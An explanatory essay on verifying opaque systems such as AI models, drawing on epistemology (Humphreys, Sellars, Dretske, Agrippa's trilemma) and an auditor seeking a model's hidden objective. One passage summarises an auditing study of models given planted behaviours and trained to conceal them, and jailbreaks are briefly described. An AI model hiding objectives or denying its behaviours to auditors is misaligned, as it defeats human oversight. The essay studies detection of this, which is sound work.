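# Verifying an opaque system: first-hand knowledge and reliance on trusted tools

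## What makes a system opaque, and what it means to verify it

An opaque system, or black box, is one whose inputs and outputs a person can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. Climate simulations, credit-scoring programs and AI models are common examples. People who depend on such a system, or have to vouch for it, often want to verify it, which means getting evidence good enough to justify believing a stated claim about it. Verification is first-hand when the checker has observed the evidence or worked it out herself, and second-hand when she takes it from another person's report or a tool's output.

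Suppose a company gives an outside auditor the complete file of an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes. It asks her whether the model has a hidden objective, a goal that shapes what it does and that it does not reveal when users ask. If the model has 70 billion weights, a fairly ordinary size, reading one per second without a break would take her about 2,200 years. She would probably still not have an answer, because none of the weights is labeled as an objective.

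*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes a 1987 passage in which the physicist Steven Weinberg describes the same predicament. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", but the turbulence and the temperature would not be labelled anywhere on it. The auditor likewise has a detailed record in which the things she needs to find are not labelled. To understand why the people who made the system cannot simply tell her what is in it, one has to know roughly how they made it.

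### What the file contains

The model is a neural network, a very long series of arithmetic steps, any one of which a person could check by hand. Its basic unit multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. With two inputs, the unit computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, f is the rule, and the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b are stored in the file. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A language model turns text into numbers, runs them through many layers (with some further operations that carry information from one word to another), and produces a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next.

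The designers choose the layout of the units, the data and a procedure for adjusting the weights, but not the weights themselves, which start as random numbers. The procedure runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that people design the rules of training, and the particular behaviours emerge from that training. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, quotes his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

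A language model has no design document to consult. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives the contrasting example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver. The app does this because a programmer wrote code for it, and an auditor can find that code. Nobody wrote code for the particular things a language model does. Training also scores only outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs on all the training examples get the same score, even if they would differ on an input that wasn't among them. The designers therefore can't tell from a good score which of the two they have, or whether it contains a hidden objective that stays dormant on the training examples.

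### Secrecy, skill and scale

A 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell, summarised in Doboszewski and Elder's *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), traces opacity to corporate or state secrecy, the observer's lack of technical skill, and the scale and complexity of the system. The company's openness removed the first of these obstacles.

If a system is opaque only because it is secret, access is enough to make it readable. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, seems to be such a system. Its owner keeps it closed, but its documentation indicates that it is not especially complex, so publishing it would probably make it readable.

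Access to a system doesn't help a person who lacks the skill to read what she has been given. She can learn, which takes years, or hire an expert. If she hires one, her verdict depends on the expert's report. Engineers would call the expert a trusted layer, which is any tool, record or person between the checker and the thing checked whose failure could make the verdict wrong.

A system can be so large that it stays opaque even to experts with full access to it. Anthropic has full access to its own models and employs some of the most skilled people in the field, yet Amodei wrote in April 2025 that neither his company nor anyone else understood how these models work. Most single units in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic's researchers have identified over 30 million "features" (combinations of units that correspond to a concept a person can name) in one mid-sized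 model, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much access helps an auditor. The experiment used 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and each trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only a chat window and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used an auxiliary model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, and it needed no access to the weights. Tools that read the network's internal numbers helped on some models and hurt on others, and none did as well as the varied openings.

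I would not read this as showing that access is worthless.

The agent ran on a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues tried only a handful of internal tools. In an earlier exercise they cite, three of four human teams did find a hidden objective. Behaviours planted by brief extra training may also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, which would make the real problem harder than the benchmark.

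*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that most methods for looking inside a network work on the intermediate numbers it produces while running on some input. Reading the weights alone is a different task, closer to reading a program than to watching one run. The auditor should ask for a machine to run the model on, because these methods can't be used with the file alone.

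*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, advises fitting the remedy to the source of the opacity. It identifies Burrell's third source, scale, as a variant of what Humphreys had already defined.

### Humphreys's definition and its gap

In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys called many computer simulations opaque because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". His 2009 paper defined opacity precisely. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if and only if X is ignorant at t of at least one of its epistemically relevant elements, those that bear on whether X knows the result. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

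The definition's reference to a time matters because opacity can disappear. Scientists run many simulations because nobody can solve the equations exactly, and Humphreys grants that an exact solution would remove the opacity. The reference to a person is more contentious. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from any limitation of the person examining the system. If he is right, a cleverer auditor would face that opacity too.

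Neural networks are essentially opaque to any human if knowing one means following every multiplication. But a short description of what all the multiplications do together might exist. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to discover a trained network's internal mechanisms, work on the belief that it does, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). The belief has limited support so far. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, found that research had got no further than toy models and small fragments of larger ones.

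Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys doesn't specify what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large, such as "the state of the simulated ocean in 2050", a scientist can know them all because there are few of them, so the simulation isn't opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. It is also unclear what knowing an element involves. The auditor can look up the value of any weight but has no idea what the weight is for. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition fits the auditor better because it allows for degrees and covers understanding as well as knowledge of values.

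He also considers letting relevance depend on what the investigator wants to find out, but rejects this because a system would then become transparent to anyone who didn't care how it worked. His objection seems right about private interests. It has less force once someone has publicly made a claim and asked for it to be checked, because the claim then determines which elements are relevant, regardless of who is investigating.

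### Four kinds of claim

"Verify the system" is therefore an incomplete instruction, like "measure the house". Suppose that the auditor's model drafts and translates contracts and writes some code. Her client might want any of these:

| Claim | Example | What the checker has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This output is correct | This clause is an accurate translation | The output agrees with the right answer |
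| Outputs are usually correct on this kind of input | It mistranslates fewer than 2% of clauses in commercial leases | The error rate is low on a fair sample of such clauses |
| The system works by this mechanism | It closes a quotation by copying the type of mark that opened it | The named parts do the work |
| It will never do X | It will never slip in a clause that favours its maker | No input at all leads to X |

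The table runs roughly from easy to hard. For a single output the system's workings can drop out altogether. If a model gives 83 × 97 as the factors of 8,051, a pencil settles the matter, and none of the 70 billion weights is relevant. (Some single outputs are much harder to check, a very long mathematical proof for instance.)

A claim about what a system usually does requires a sample that resembles the inputs the system will meet later. A low error rate on leases is weak evidence of a low error rate on merger agreements. Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists can establish this kind of reliability without examining the system's inner workings, so long as other methods provide independent checks on the results.

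OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each unit connects to only a few dozen others. The researchers then looked for the mechanism that determines whether a string in Python code closes with a single or double quotation mark. In one model, two units near the input detect the opening quotation mark and classify its type, and a later step copies that type across the intervening text to the end. The circuit still did the task after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. This is good evidence for a mechanism, but only for one trivial behaviour in a model that is far smaller than the leading ones and still largely uninterpreted.

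A claim that a model never does X is even harder to verify, because a single counterexample would refute it, however many tests the model had passed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 pieces each, which is too many to test. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, and Amodei points out that the only way to discover that one exists is to find it. Without testing every input, a checker would need an argument that covers them all. For a neural network, this probably means knowing the mechanism of the whole model, or of enough of it to rule out X.

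The auditor's question belongs in two places in the table because each answer needs different evidence. To answer "yes, there is a hidden objective", she has to find one and demonstrate it, whereas answering "no" is very like making a "never" claim, for which a failed search is weak support. In the *AuditBench* experiment, every model had something to find, and the agent with only a chat window missed it in nearly two thirds of its runs.

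### Relying on things and trusting people

Whatever claim the auditor settles on, she will need help from software, the company's records and colleagues. She relies on a thing when she acts on the expectation that it will work. Trusting a person involves more, because a person can know that someone is counting on her, can accept the responsibility, and can lie. Philosophers often distinguish the two by noting that a colleague who invents readings betrays the auditor, whereas a broken thermometer only disappoints her. In the phrase "trusted layer", "trusted" means only "depended on", so it applies to both thermometers and colleagues.

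The two are hard to keep apart in practice. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, describe a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the software's limits will be more careful. Only the developer forms beliefs reliably from the display, so reliability belongs to the person and the machine together. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most users, who can't judge the machine for themselves, have to depend on certification, which again means trusting people. *Appraising Black-Boxed Technology* (2018) describes four ways of appraising a closed device. Two of them, expert testimony and social vetting, also depend on other people; the others are the user's own understanding and testing through experience.

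One remaining question is whether any verification of an opaque system can be first-hand. Even the auditor who "sees every number" sees the numbers on a screen. She relies on software to display them from a file, and on the company's word that the file is the model it runs.

If the answer is no, the next question is whether relying on layers can still give her knowledge. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long asked whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that the user of a computer simulation need not know what happens in between. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a belief in a result is justified if the process behind it tends to yield true beliefs. The believer should also have reasons to think that it does, drawn from validation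 tests, robustness checks, the method's track record and expert knowledge. But she gets those reasons through other tools and people, each of which seems to need its own check, a difficulty known as the regress of trust.

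## What can be seen first-hand and what has to be inferred

Suppose the auditor writes in her report, "I examined the weights and found no hidden objective." She saw numbers on a screen and inferred from them that the model had no hidden objective. Anyone deciding how far to rely on the report has to separate what she saw from what she inferred, which is easier for her than for her readers. Philosophers disagree about where perception ends and inference begins, and about whether anyone ever perceives a fact without the help of other knowledge.

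### Plato's jury

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, a young mathematician suggests that knowledge is true opinion. Socrates disagrees, using an example from the law courts. A skilled speaker with limited time persuades a jury that a robbery took place, though none of the jurors saw it. If they reach the right verdict for fair reasons, they have a true opinion, but Socrates denies that they have knowledge, because he thinks only an eyewitness can know such a thing.

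Nawar, who defends the passage, notes that the commentators Burnyeat and Bostock find a gross inconsistency in it. Socrates' complaint about the clock suggests that a speaker with more time could have taught the jurors the truth, but his remark about eyewitnesses suggests that no amount of time would have been enough.

For an auditor, the two remarks apply to different kinds of claims. If the company says that it deleted a set of training documents in March, she is in the jurors' position, because the event is over and she wasn't there. If it says that the model mistranslates a certain clause, she can run the clause and witness a new instance of the error. Most philosophers today would say that the jurors can also have knowledge if their informants are good enough, since otherwise hardly anyone would know their own date of birth. But a client who reads the auditor's report is still in the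 jurors' position on everything in it, including what the auditor saw for herself.

### Acquaintance and description

In Bertrand Russell's view, even an eyewitness to a robbery is not directly aware of the robbery itself. His 1912 chapter *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* defines acquaintance as direct awareness of a thing, without inference or knowledge of truths. When he looks at his table and touches it, he is acquainted with a colour, a shape and a hardness, which he calls sense-data. He knows the table itself only by description, as the physical object that causes those sense-data. He thinks one can doubt that the table exists, but not that the sense-data do. He also knows other people's minds only by description, through what he perceives of their bodies.

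By this standard, the auditor is acquainted with dark shapes on a bright background. She knows a weight through a description, "the stored number that makes the screen show these shapes". Russell points out that we can know a description fits something without knowing what it fits, as when we know before an election that the candidate with the most votes will win. Similarly, the auditor knows that some number in the file is the highest before she has found it. "The model's hidden objective" is a riskier description because it may fit nothing.

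Russell held that all knowledge rests on acquaintance. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by acquaintance and description* (1998) connects his distinction with foundationalism, the view that justified beliefs rest on some that need no support from others. If this is right, the regress of trust ends, but only at sensations such as patches of colour, and everything the client is paying to find out has to be inferred.

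### Seeing a duck and seeing that it is a duck

Fred Dretske held that people see ordinary objects, and he distinguished seeing a thing from seeing that something is so. To see a thing, a viewer must visually differentiate it from its immediate surroundings, according to a passage from his 1969 book *Seeing and Knowing* quoted in the forum post *Dretske on seeing*. The thing has to look some way to her, and different from what is around it, but she needn't have any belief about it. A toddler can see a duck without having heard of ducks, but to see *that* it is a duck she would have to recognise it as one. Dretske (1983), in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, attributes the difference to how the mind codes the information. Perception delivers it in a rich analog form, and the conceptual part of the mind then selects from it.

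An auditor reading a model's weights sees that one of them is 0.0173, but she does not see that the model is honest, in the sense of having no hidden objective. To see that, she would have to tell an honest model's weights from a dishonest one's by looking at them, and no one has shown that they can. She might find out indirectly by using a tool, as a driver sees that the tank is nearly empty by looking at the fuel gauge. She would then depend on the tool working, as the driver depends on the gauge being connected to the tank.

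Dretske also held that people see every object they visually differentiate, whether or not they notice it. *Dretske on non-epistemic seeing* (2017) argues against this. The dispute affects what an auditor means by "I looked through all of it". If she scrolls past ten thousand numbers and one is oddly large, Dretske would say she saw it, but his critic might disagree. On either view, her failure to report an odd number is evidence that there wasn't one only if she would have noticed it. It is therefore more useful to record what she was looking for than just that she looked.

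The opposite mistake is to see something and dismiss it. *Does Perceiving Entail Knowing?* describes a hypothetical experiment in which a person sees a giant mechanical rabbit enter the room beating a drum, but reasonably disbelieves it because of what he thinks is going on. According to the paper, he sees that the rabbit is there without believing that it is. Similarly, an auditor who trusts the company might see the model insert a strange clause and blame a display fault. If she records only what she came to believe, her readers won't learn what she saw.

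### Whether an observation can stand alone

Wilfrid Sellars denied that any observation could be a foundation of the kind Russell wanted. In his 1956 lectures, *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, he considers someone who looks at an object and reports "This is green." A thermometer also responds reliably to its surroundings but knows nothing, so reliable responses are not enough for knowledge. Sellars adds two conditions. The report must have authority, which means that others can infer from it that something green is there. The speaker must also recognise this authority, so she has to know that her saying "This is green" in normal conditions is a reliable sign of green things. She could not learn this general fact by looking at one object. On this account, nobody can know any particular fact by observation without knowing a good deal else.

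Sellars thinks that an observer sees an object's colour directly, without inferring it, but that her seeing counts as knowledge only because she could justify what she says.

This seems to start another regress. To know that her reports are reliable, she needs evidence from earlier observations, which would count as knowledge only if she already knew that her reports were reliable. Sellars replies that she must *now* know that the earlier cases occurred, but need not have known it then. As a child she said "green" in front of green things out of trained habit, and those episodes became evidence once she could look back on them. The reply is a little strained, since people don't usually remember facts they never knew, but it describes quite well how people come to trust their own eyes.

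By this argument, an auditor who reads "0.0173" off a screen knows the weight only if she knows that the display matches the stored number. Displays often round, so a stored value of 0.01734 could also appear as 0.0173. Her notes should therefore record the program that displayed the file, the machine it ran on and the number of decimal places shown.

Some philosophers think that Sellars asks too much, and that perception justifies beliefs directly. James Pryor defended a view of this kind in 2000. In an example from French (2014), an experience as of a lemon gives a person rational warrant to believe that a lemon is there. A small child seems entitled to that belief, although she could not say how reliable her reports are. Defenders of the view grant that background knowledge can remove the justification. *The Epistemology of Perception*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points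 out that people who know the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal, do not believe that the lines are unequal. But this does not show that the justification depended on background knowledge in the first place.

This seems right about children and lemons, but the auditor's experience directly justifies, at most, the belief that certain numerals are on the screen. On either view, she needs further support to say that the numerals match the file, and much more to say anything about objectives.

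Sellars thought that knowledge is possible and that inquiry is rational because it corrects itself. People can question any of their beliefs, as long as they hold on to others while they do so. The auditor can test the display program while relying on her arithmetic, and on another day check her arithmetic with a program.

### A network checked by hand

When a system is small enough, a person can do the whole job herself. Exclusive-or is a rule for two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The output should be 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. Three units can compute it, if each outputs 1 when its sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. The sums are:

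- Unit A: x₁ + x₂ − 0.5
- Unit B: x₁ + x₂ − 1.5
- Output unit: A − B − 0.5

There are only four possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Sum in A | A | Sum in B | B | Sum in output unit | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

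Anyone who works through these twelve sums has verified first-hand that the network computes exclusive-or. Because the table covers every allowed input, she has also verified a "never" claim, that the network never outputs 1 when the inputs match. She can also see how the network works. A computes OR, since it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and B computes AND, since it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The output unit gives 1 when A is 1 and B is 0.

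She still relied on her eyesight, her memory and the arithmetic she learned at school. If that disqualified her, nobody would ever have verified anything first-hand. A more serious limit is that she has checked only nine numbers on a page (six weights and three constants). If a manufacturer tells her that a chip contains this network, she has not checked whether it does.

She can even settle a claim about infinitely many networks. No single unit of this type computes exclusive-or, whatever its weights w₁ and w₂ and its constant b. To give the right outputs, it would have to meet four conditions:

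- b ≤ 0 (inputs 0 and 0)
- w₁ + b > 0 (inputs 1 and 0)
- w₂ + b > 0 (inputs 0 and 1)
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 (inputs 1 and 1)

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no such unit exists. A person could not establish this by trying out weights, however many she tried.

However, checking every output does not establish how a network works. Suppose A's sum is x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, B's is x₂ − x₁ − 0.5, and the output unit's is A + B − 0.5. This network gives the same outputs as the original for all four pairs of 0s and 1s, but by a different mechanism, in which A outputs 1 only for the input 1, 0 and B only for 0, 1. The outputs can differ for other numbers. For the input 2, 0, the original network outputs 0 and the new one outputs 1.

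The method soon becomes impossible as the network grows. Each extra input doubles the number of rows, so a network with 20 inputs has 1,048,576 rows, and a person who spent a minute on each would need about two years without sleep. Each row also takes longer to work out. A typical language model does roughly one multiplication per weight for every word-piece it produces, so an auditor doing one multiplication per second would need as long to work out a single word-piece as to read the whole file of weights at the same rate. Even then, she probably couldn't say what most of the units had contributed, because few of them do anything as easy to name as OR and AND.

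### Algorithm, code and run

Seeing every part of a system is different from knowing how it works. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* observes that calls for transparency sometimes equate the two. Kathleen Creel's 2020 paper, *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency into three forms. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, which requires more than being able to read the code. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data.

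Creel argues that a person can know a system's algorithm, its code or what happened in a particular run without knowing the other two. Programmers can write the same algorithm in very different ways, so knowing the algorithm does not tell anyone how a given program works. Someone who knows both the algorithm and the code may still not know what happened in a particular run. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data even when the algorithm and code are correct.

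Applied to systems of three sizes, her definitions give roughly these results:

| What a person can know | Ten-line program | Web browser | Large neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The algorithm | All of it | That of many single components | The training procedure; only fragments of what it produced |
| How the code carries it out | All of it, apart from any library it calls | Any part she chooses to study, but not the whole | Each arithmetic step, but seldom what the step is for |
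| What happened in a run | Every step, if she trusts the machine's printout | Selected events, from logs | Every number in principle, in a record too long to read |

The exception for libraries is important because even a ten-line program that calls a library function depends on code the programmer may never have read. Creel gives the example of a Python function for calculating integrals. It may accept a kind of data, handle it differently than the programmer expects, and return a plausible number without warning.

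A browser has millions of lines of code. If the company publishes them, a skilled person can read any of them but can't keep in mind how they all interact. Large programs also accumulate kludges, local fixes that work but have no principled basis. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg described this problem in climate models, and a browser that programmers have patched for decades presumably has it too. Even specialists miss errors in code they use constantly. Creel reports that scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard cosmology packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that the field had not known about.

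People know the algorithm that trains a neural network, but mostly not the algorithm that training produces. Creel grants that someone with the weights and the input could trace every unit's response in a smaller network and so predict how it will classify an image. But they would not learn from this why the classification was right or how much each unit contributed to it.

The data used in training can be just as hard to survey. Researchers at Google wanted to know what an image-recognition network responded to when it labelled something a dumbbell. They started from random noise and repeatedly altered it to raise the network's score for "dumbbell". The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with pieces of arm attached. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency, because it brought out a feature of the training data. But the researchers saw only the arms in the generated pictures. They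 inferred, with a "maybe", that the network had never received a photograph of a dumbbell without an arm. Checking this first-hand would have required looking through the training photographs of dumbbells.

### Whether understanding can be passed on

No one can study all of a large system alone, so an auditor will often hear about a mechanism from someone else. If that person is reliable, the auditor can come to know that the mechanism exists. The philosopher Alison Hills has argued that understanding is harder to pass on. She holds that to understand why something is so, a person must be able to explain it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same for similar cases. Hearing and believing an explanation does not by itself give someone these abilities.

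Suppose someone tells the client that the three-unit network computes exclusive-or because its output unit combines an OR with an AND. She could repeat this explanation perfectly, but she couldn't work out from it what would happen if the constant in unit B were −2.5 instead of −1.5. A person who has worked through the table can answer that B's sum would never be above zero, so B would always output 0 and the whole network would compute OR.

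One objection is that people often seem to gain understanding from reports. A passenger who hears from the guard that a tree has fallen on the line understands at once why the train is late. Paulina Sliwa argues that understanding is simply a form of knowledge. If so, the client only lacks some further knowledge, such as what the constant does, and somebody could tell her that too.

Hills's side can answer that the passenger already knew what fallen trees do to trains, and could have worked out without help what a fallen pylon would do. The guard supplied one missing detail to someone who had the relevant abilities. The client lacks those abilities, and telling her more may or may not help her acquire them. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "understand", but Hills seems to be right on the practical question. A person who has only heard about a mechanism can't easily judge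 what the system will do on inputs her informant didn't mention, and a "never" claim depends on those inputs.

The auditor can find out whether she has her own evidence for a mechanism or only the company's description of it. She can choose one part of the mechanism, write down how the outputs should change if she alters that part, then make the change and check the outputs. If her prediction comes true, she has some evidence of her own for the mechanism. If she can't make a prediction, she should record the mechanism as something the company told her.

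## Listing what a verdict depends on, and where the list can stop

A test score that an auditor reads off a screen is right only if many other things worked properly. She should list those things before deciding how far to rely on the score. It helps to start with a much more modest claim than "the model has no hidden objective", such as the company's report that its model scored 90% on a contract law test by answering 900 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly.

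### The layers behind one score

She can find the trusted layers by working backwards from the sentence in the company's report and asking at each step what could have gone wrong without anyone noticing.

| Layer | A failure that could make the verdict wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Test items | Someone removed the fifty hardest questions |
| Grader | The grading program accepts "B or C" when the answer is B |
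| Logging | The log kept the best of three attempts at each question |
| Software that runs the model | It cut off long questions before the model received the end |
| Hardware | A faulty memory chip altered some of the weights during the run |
| Identity of the model | The company tested a newer model than the one it sells |
| Person reporting | An employee copied the figure from the wrong row, or made it up |

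The list depends on what the claim means. If "scored 90%" means only that 900 answers matched the answer key, a mistake in the key does not make the claim false. If it means that 900 answers were correct in law, the claim also depends on the lawyers who wrote the key. A client who takes the score to mean that the model is good at contract law is also relying on the questions being typical of the work and absent from the model's training data.

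A less precise claim still depends on the grader, but the grader's errors are less likely to make it false. A single misgraded answer falsifies "exactly 90%", while falsifying "between 88% and 92%" would take a net error of more than 20 answers. If the auditor takes the score from the log, they can leave the program that drew the chart in the company's report off the list.

A full list could easily have twenty entries instead of seven, because most layers depend on other layers. The grader, for example, is a program, so it depends on the software that translates it into machine instructions and on the machine that runs them.

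### Twenty layers at 99%

Suppose each of twenty layers has a 99% chance of working well enough not to spoil the verdict. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them work is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

The auditor may not know whether the layers fail independently. One machine might run both the model and the grader, for example. But the chance that at least one layer fails is never greater than the sum of the layers' separate chances of failing. For 20 layers that each have a 1% chance of failing, that sum is 20%, so the chance that all of them work is at least 80%. It is exactly 80% if no two layers ever fail together, and 99% if they all fail on the same occasions. The verdict could also be right by luck after a layer has failed, so its chance of being right is at least 80%, and may be higher than the chance that every layer works.

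The same sum can help her decide what to check. Suppose nineteen layers are each 99.9% reliable and one, the company's statement of which model it tested, is 90% reliable. The minimum is then 100 − 1.9 − 10, or 88.1%. Making the nineteen good layers perfect would raise it to 90%, while improving the weak one to 99% would raise it to 97.1%.

These sums are only as accurate as their inputs. A layer that nobody thought of counts as perfectly reliable. The auditor's figure of 99% for the grader probably comes from somebody who tested it with other tools and reported the result, so she would have to add the test, those tools and the report to her list.

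### Agrippa's three options

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, illustrate the problem with a man who fears there is a poisonous snake under his bed. A neighbour tells him that one has escaped. The man asks how he knows, and the neighbour shows him a text message from the police. The man rings the head of police, who heard the news from the director of the zoo, who heard it from the curator of the reptile house. Each new source gives him a reason to believe the previous one, and each time he can ask for a further reason.

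The Greek physician and philosopher Sextus Empiricus described where such questioning leads. Scholars usually credit the argument to Agrippa, a sceptic who probably lived in the first century AD. Someone who has to keep giving reasons can go on forever, return to a reason they have already used, or stop at an assumption. Sextus thought that none of these would justify the original belief. An endless chain of reasons has no starting point, and a circle uses the belief to support itself. Stopping at an assumption is arbitrary unless the person can explain why they stopped there, and that explanation is another reason.

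Sextus's remedy was to suspend judgement but still go along with appearances and custom. Atkinson and Peijnenburg note that a sceptic could therefore take his neighbour's word about the snake. An auditor who followed this advice would write "the score appears to be 90%" and let her client act on it. But she would have to write the same thing whether she had spent a month testing the grader or had copied the figure from a press release, and the client is paying her to tell those two cases apart.

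### Stopping, circling and going on

Aristotle had already considered these options and thought that the chain could properly stop, because people know some things without demonstration. Foundationalists agree with him. On their view, the auditor can stop at what she has seen or worked out for herself. If she marks a hundred of the model's answers by hand and counts ninety ticks, she does not have to justify her ability to count. The usual objection is Sextus's, that any stopping place is arbitrary. A more practical objection is that she has seen or worked out very little on her list for herself. She can check the grader by marking answers by hand, but she still relies on the log to show that the model gave those answers.

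Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by belonging to a system of beliefs that fit together, so justification doesn't have to run along a chain. The auditor could then let the log, the grader's total and the bill for computer time support one another, since a run of 1,000 questions should have cost about as much as the bill shows. Bertrand Russell objected in 1906 that false beliefs can fit together too. Bishop Stubbs died in his bed, but "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" fits with a suitable set of other falsehoods. A company that made up a score could also make up a log and a bill to match. A bill sent directly by an outside computing supplier would be better evidence, but only if the supplier had no part in the deception, which the auditor would also have to check.

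Almost no one defended an endless chain of reasons until around 2000, when Peter Klein argued that it was the only acceptable option. He starts from two principles: nothing may appear among its own supports, and every reason needs a further reason. Together they require a chain that never ends or repeats. Klein does not expect anyone to recite it all: "We get tired. We have to eat. We have satisfied the enquirers. We die." A person need only trace the reasons as far as the situation requires, provided that more are available. This view is quite attractive for the auditor, because it lets her stop when her client has no more questions, as long as she could answer the next one. A written list helps because a doubtful reader can see where she stopped and carry on.

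Michael Bergmann objects that Klein faces a dilemma. If only justified beliefs can support other beliefs, the auditor would need to hold infinitely many beliefs, which nobody does. If unjustified beliefs can also give support, Klein has allowed her knowledge to rest on an unjustified foundation, which he wanted to avoid.

### A chain with no bottom

Atkinson and Peijnenburg think there is a way out, because the far end of a long chain may make hardly any difference to the near end. Their argument comes from an old dispute about probability. The philosopher C. I. Lewis held from 1929 onwards that a probable belief must ultimately rest on something certain, because otherwise one would have to multiply an endless series of fractions and would get zero. The auditor's own multiplication might seem to support him, since the chance that 500 independent layers all work, at 99% each, is less than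 1%. Russell made the same argument in 1948 but admitted his mistake when Hans Reichenbach pointed it out, though Lewis was not persuaded.

Lewis had left out the cases in which a claim is true although its support is false. There could be a snake under the bed even if the text message was a hoax. Let p be the probability of a claim and p′ the probability of the claim that supports it. Let a be the probability that the claim is true if its support is true, and b the probability that it is true if its support is false. Then

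p = a·p′ + b(1 − p′) = b + (a − b)p′

Atkinson and Peijnenburg work through an example with a = 0.99 and b = 0.04, which gives p = 0.04 + 0.95p′. If the supporting claim has a probability of 0.7, the next claim up has a probability of 0.705, and the one after that about 0.71. Only one value stays the same from link to link, and that is 0.8, because 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 from both sides of the equation gives

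p − 0.8 = 0.95(p′ − 0.8)

Each link therefore removes 5% of whatever distance from 0.8 remains. The table shows the probability at the top of the chain if the claim at the bottom is certainly false, and if it is certainly true:

| Number of links | Bottom claim false | Bottom claim true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.795 | 0.801 |
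| Endless | 0.8 | 0.8 |

So Lewis was wrong to think that an endless chain must bring the probability down to zero. With these numbers, the probability approaches 0.8, whatever lies at the bottom. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations". An auditor could therefore stop once the rest of the chain could no longer change her answer by enough to matter to her, and she could set that threshold in advance.

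The table also shows, however, that the bottom claim still matters in an audit of ordinary length. After twenty links, the top claim is 87% probable if the bottom claim is true and 51% probable if it is false. This influence fades most slowly when the links are good, because the rate depends on a − b, the difference that the support makes. For a perfect copy of a file, a is 1 and b is 0, so the last copy in a series is exactly as trustworthy as the original, and the original's influence never fades. Atkinson and Peijnenburg prove that the influence also never fades completely if the links approach perfection fast enough along the chain.

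An endless chain also doesn't always give a high probability. The probability is b/(1 − a + b), so if b were 0.01 instead of 0.04, it would be 0.5, and if b were 0.001, it would be about 0.09. The 0.8 depends on claims being true fairly often even when their support fails, which is an odd thing for an auditor to count on. If her chain ends in something well established, extra links only weaken the support it gives, so she has reason to keep the chain short.

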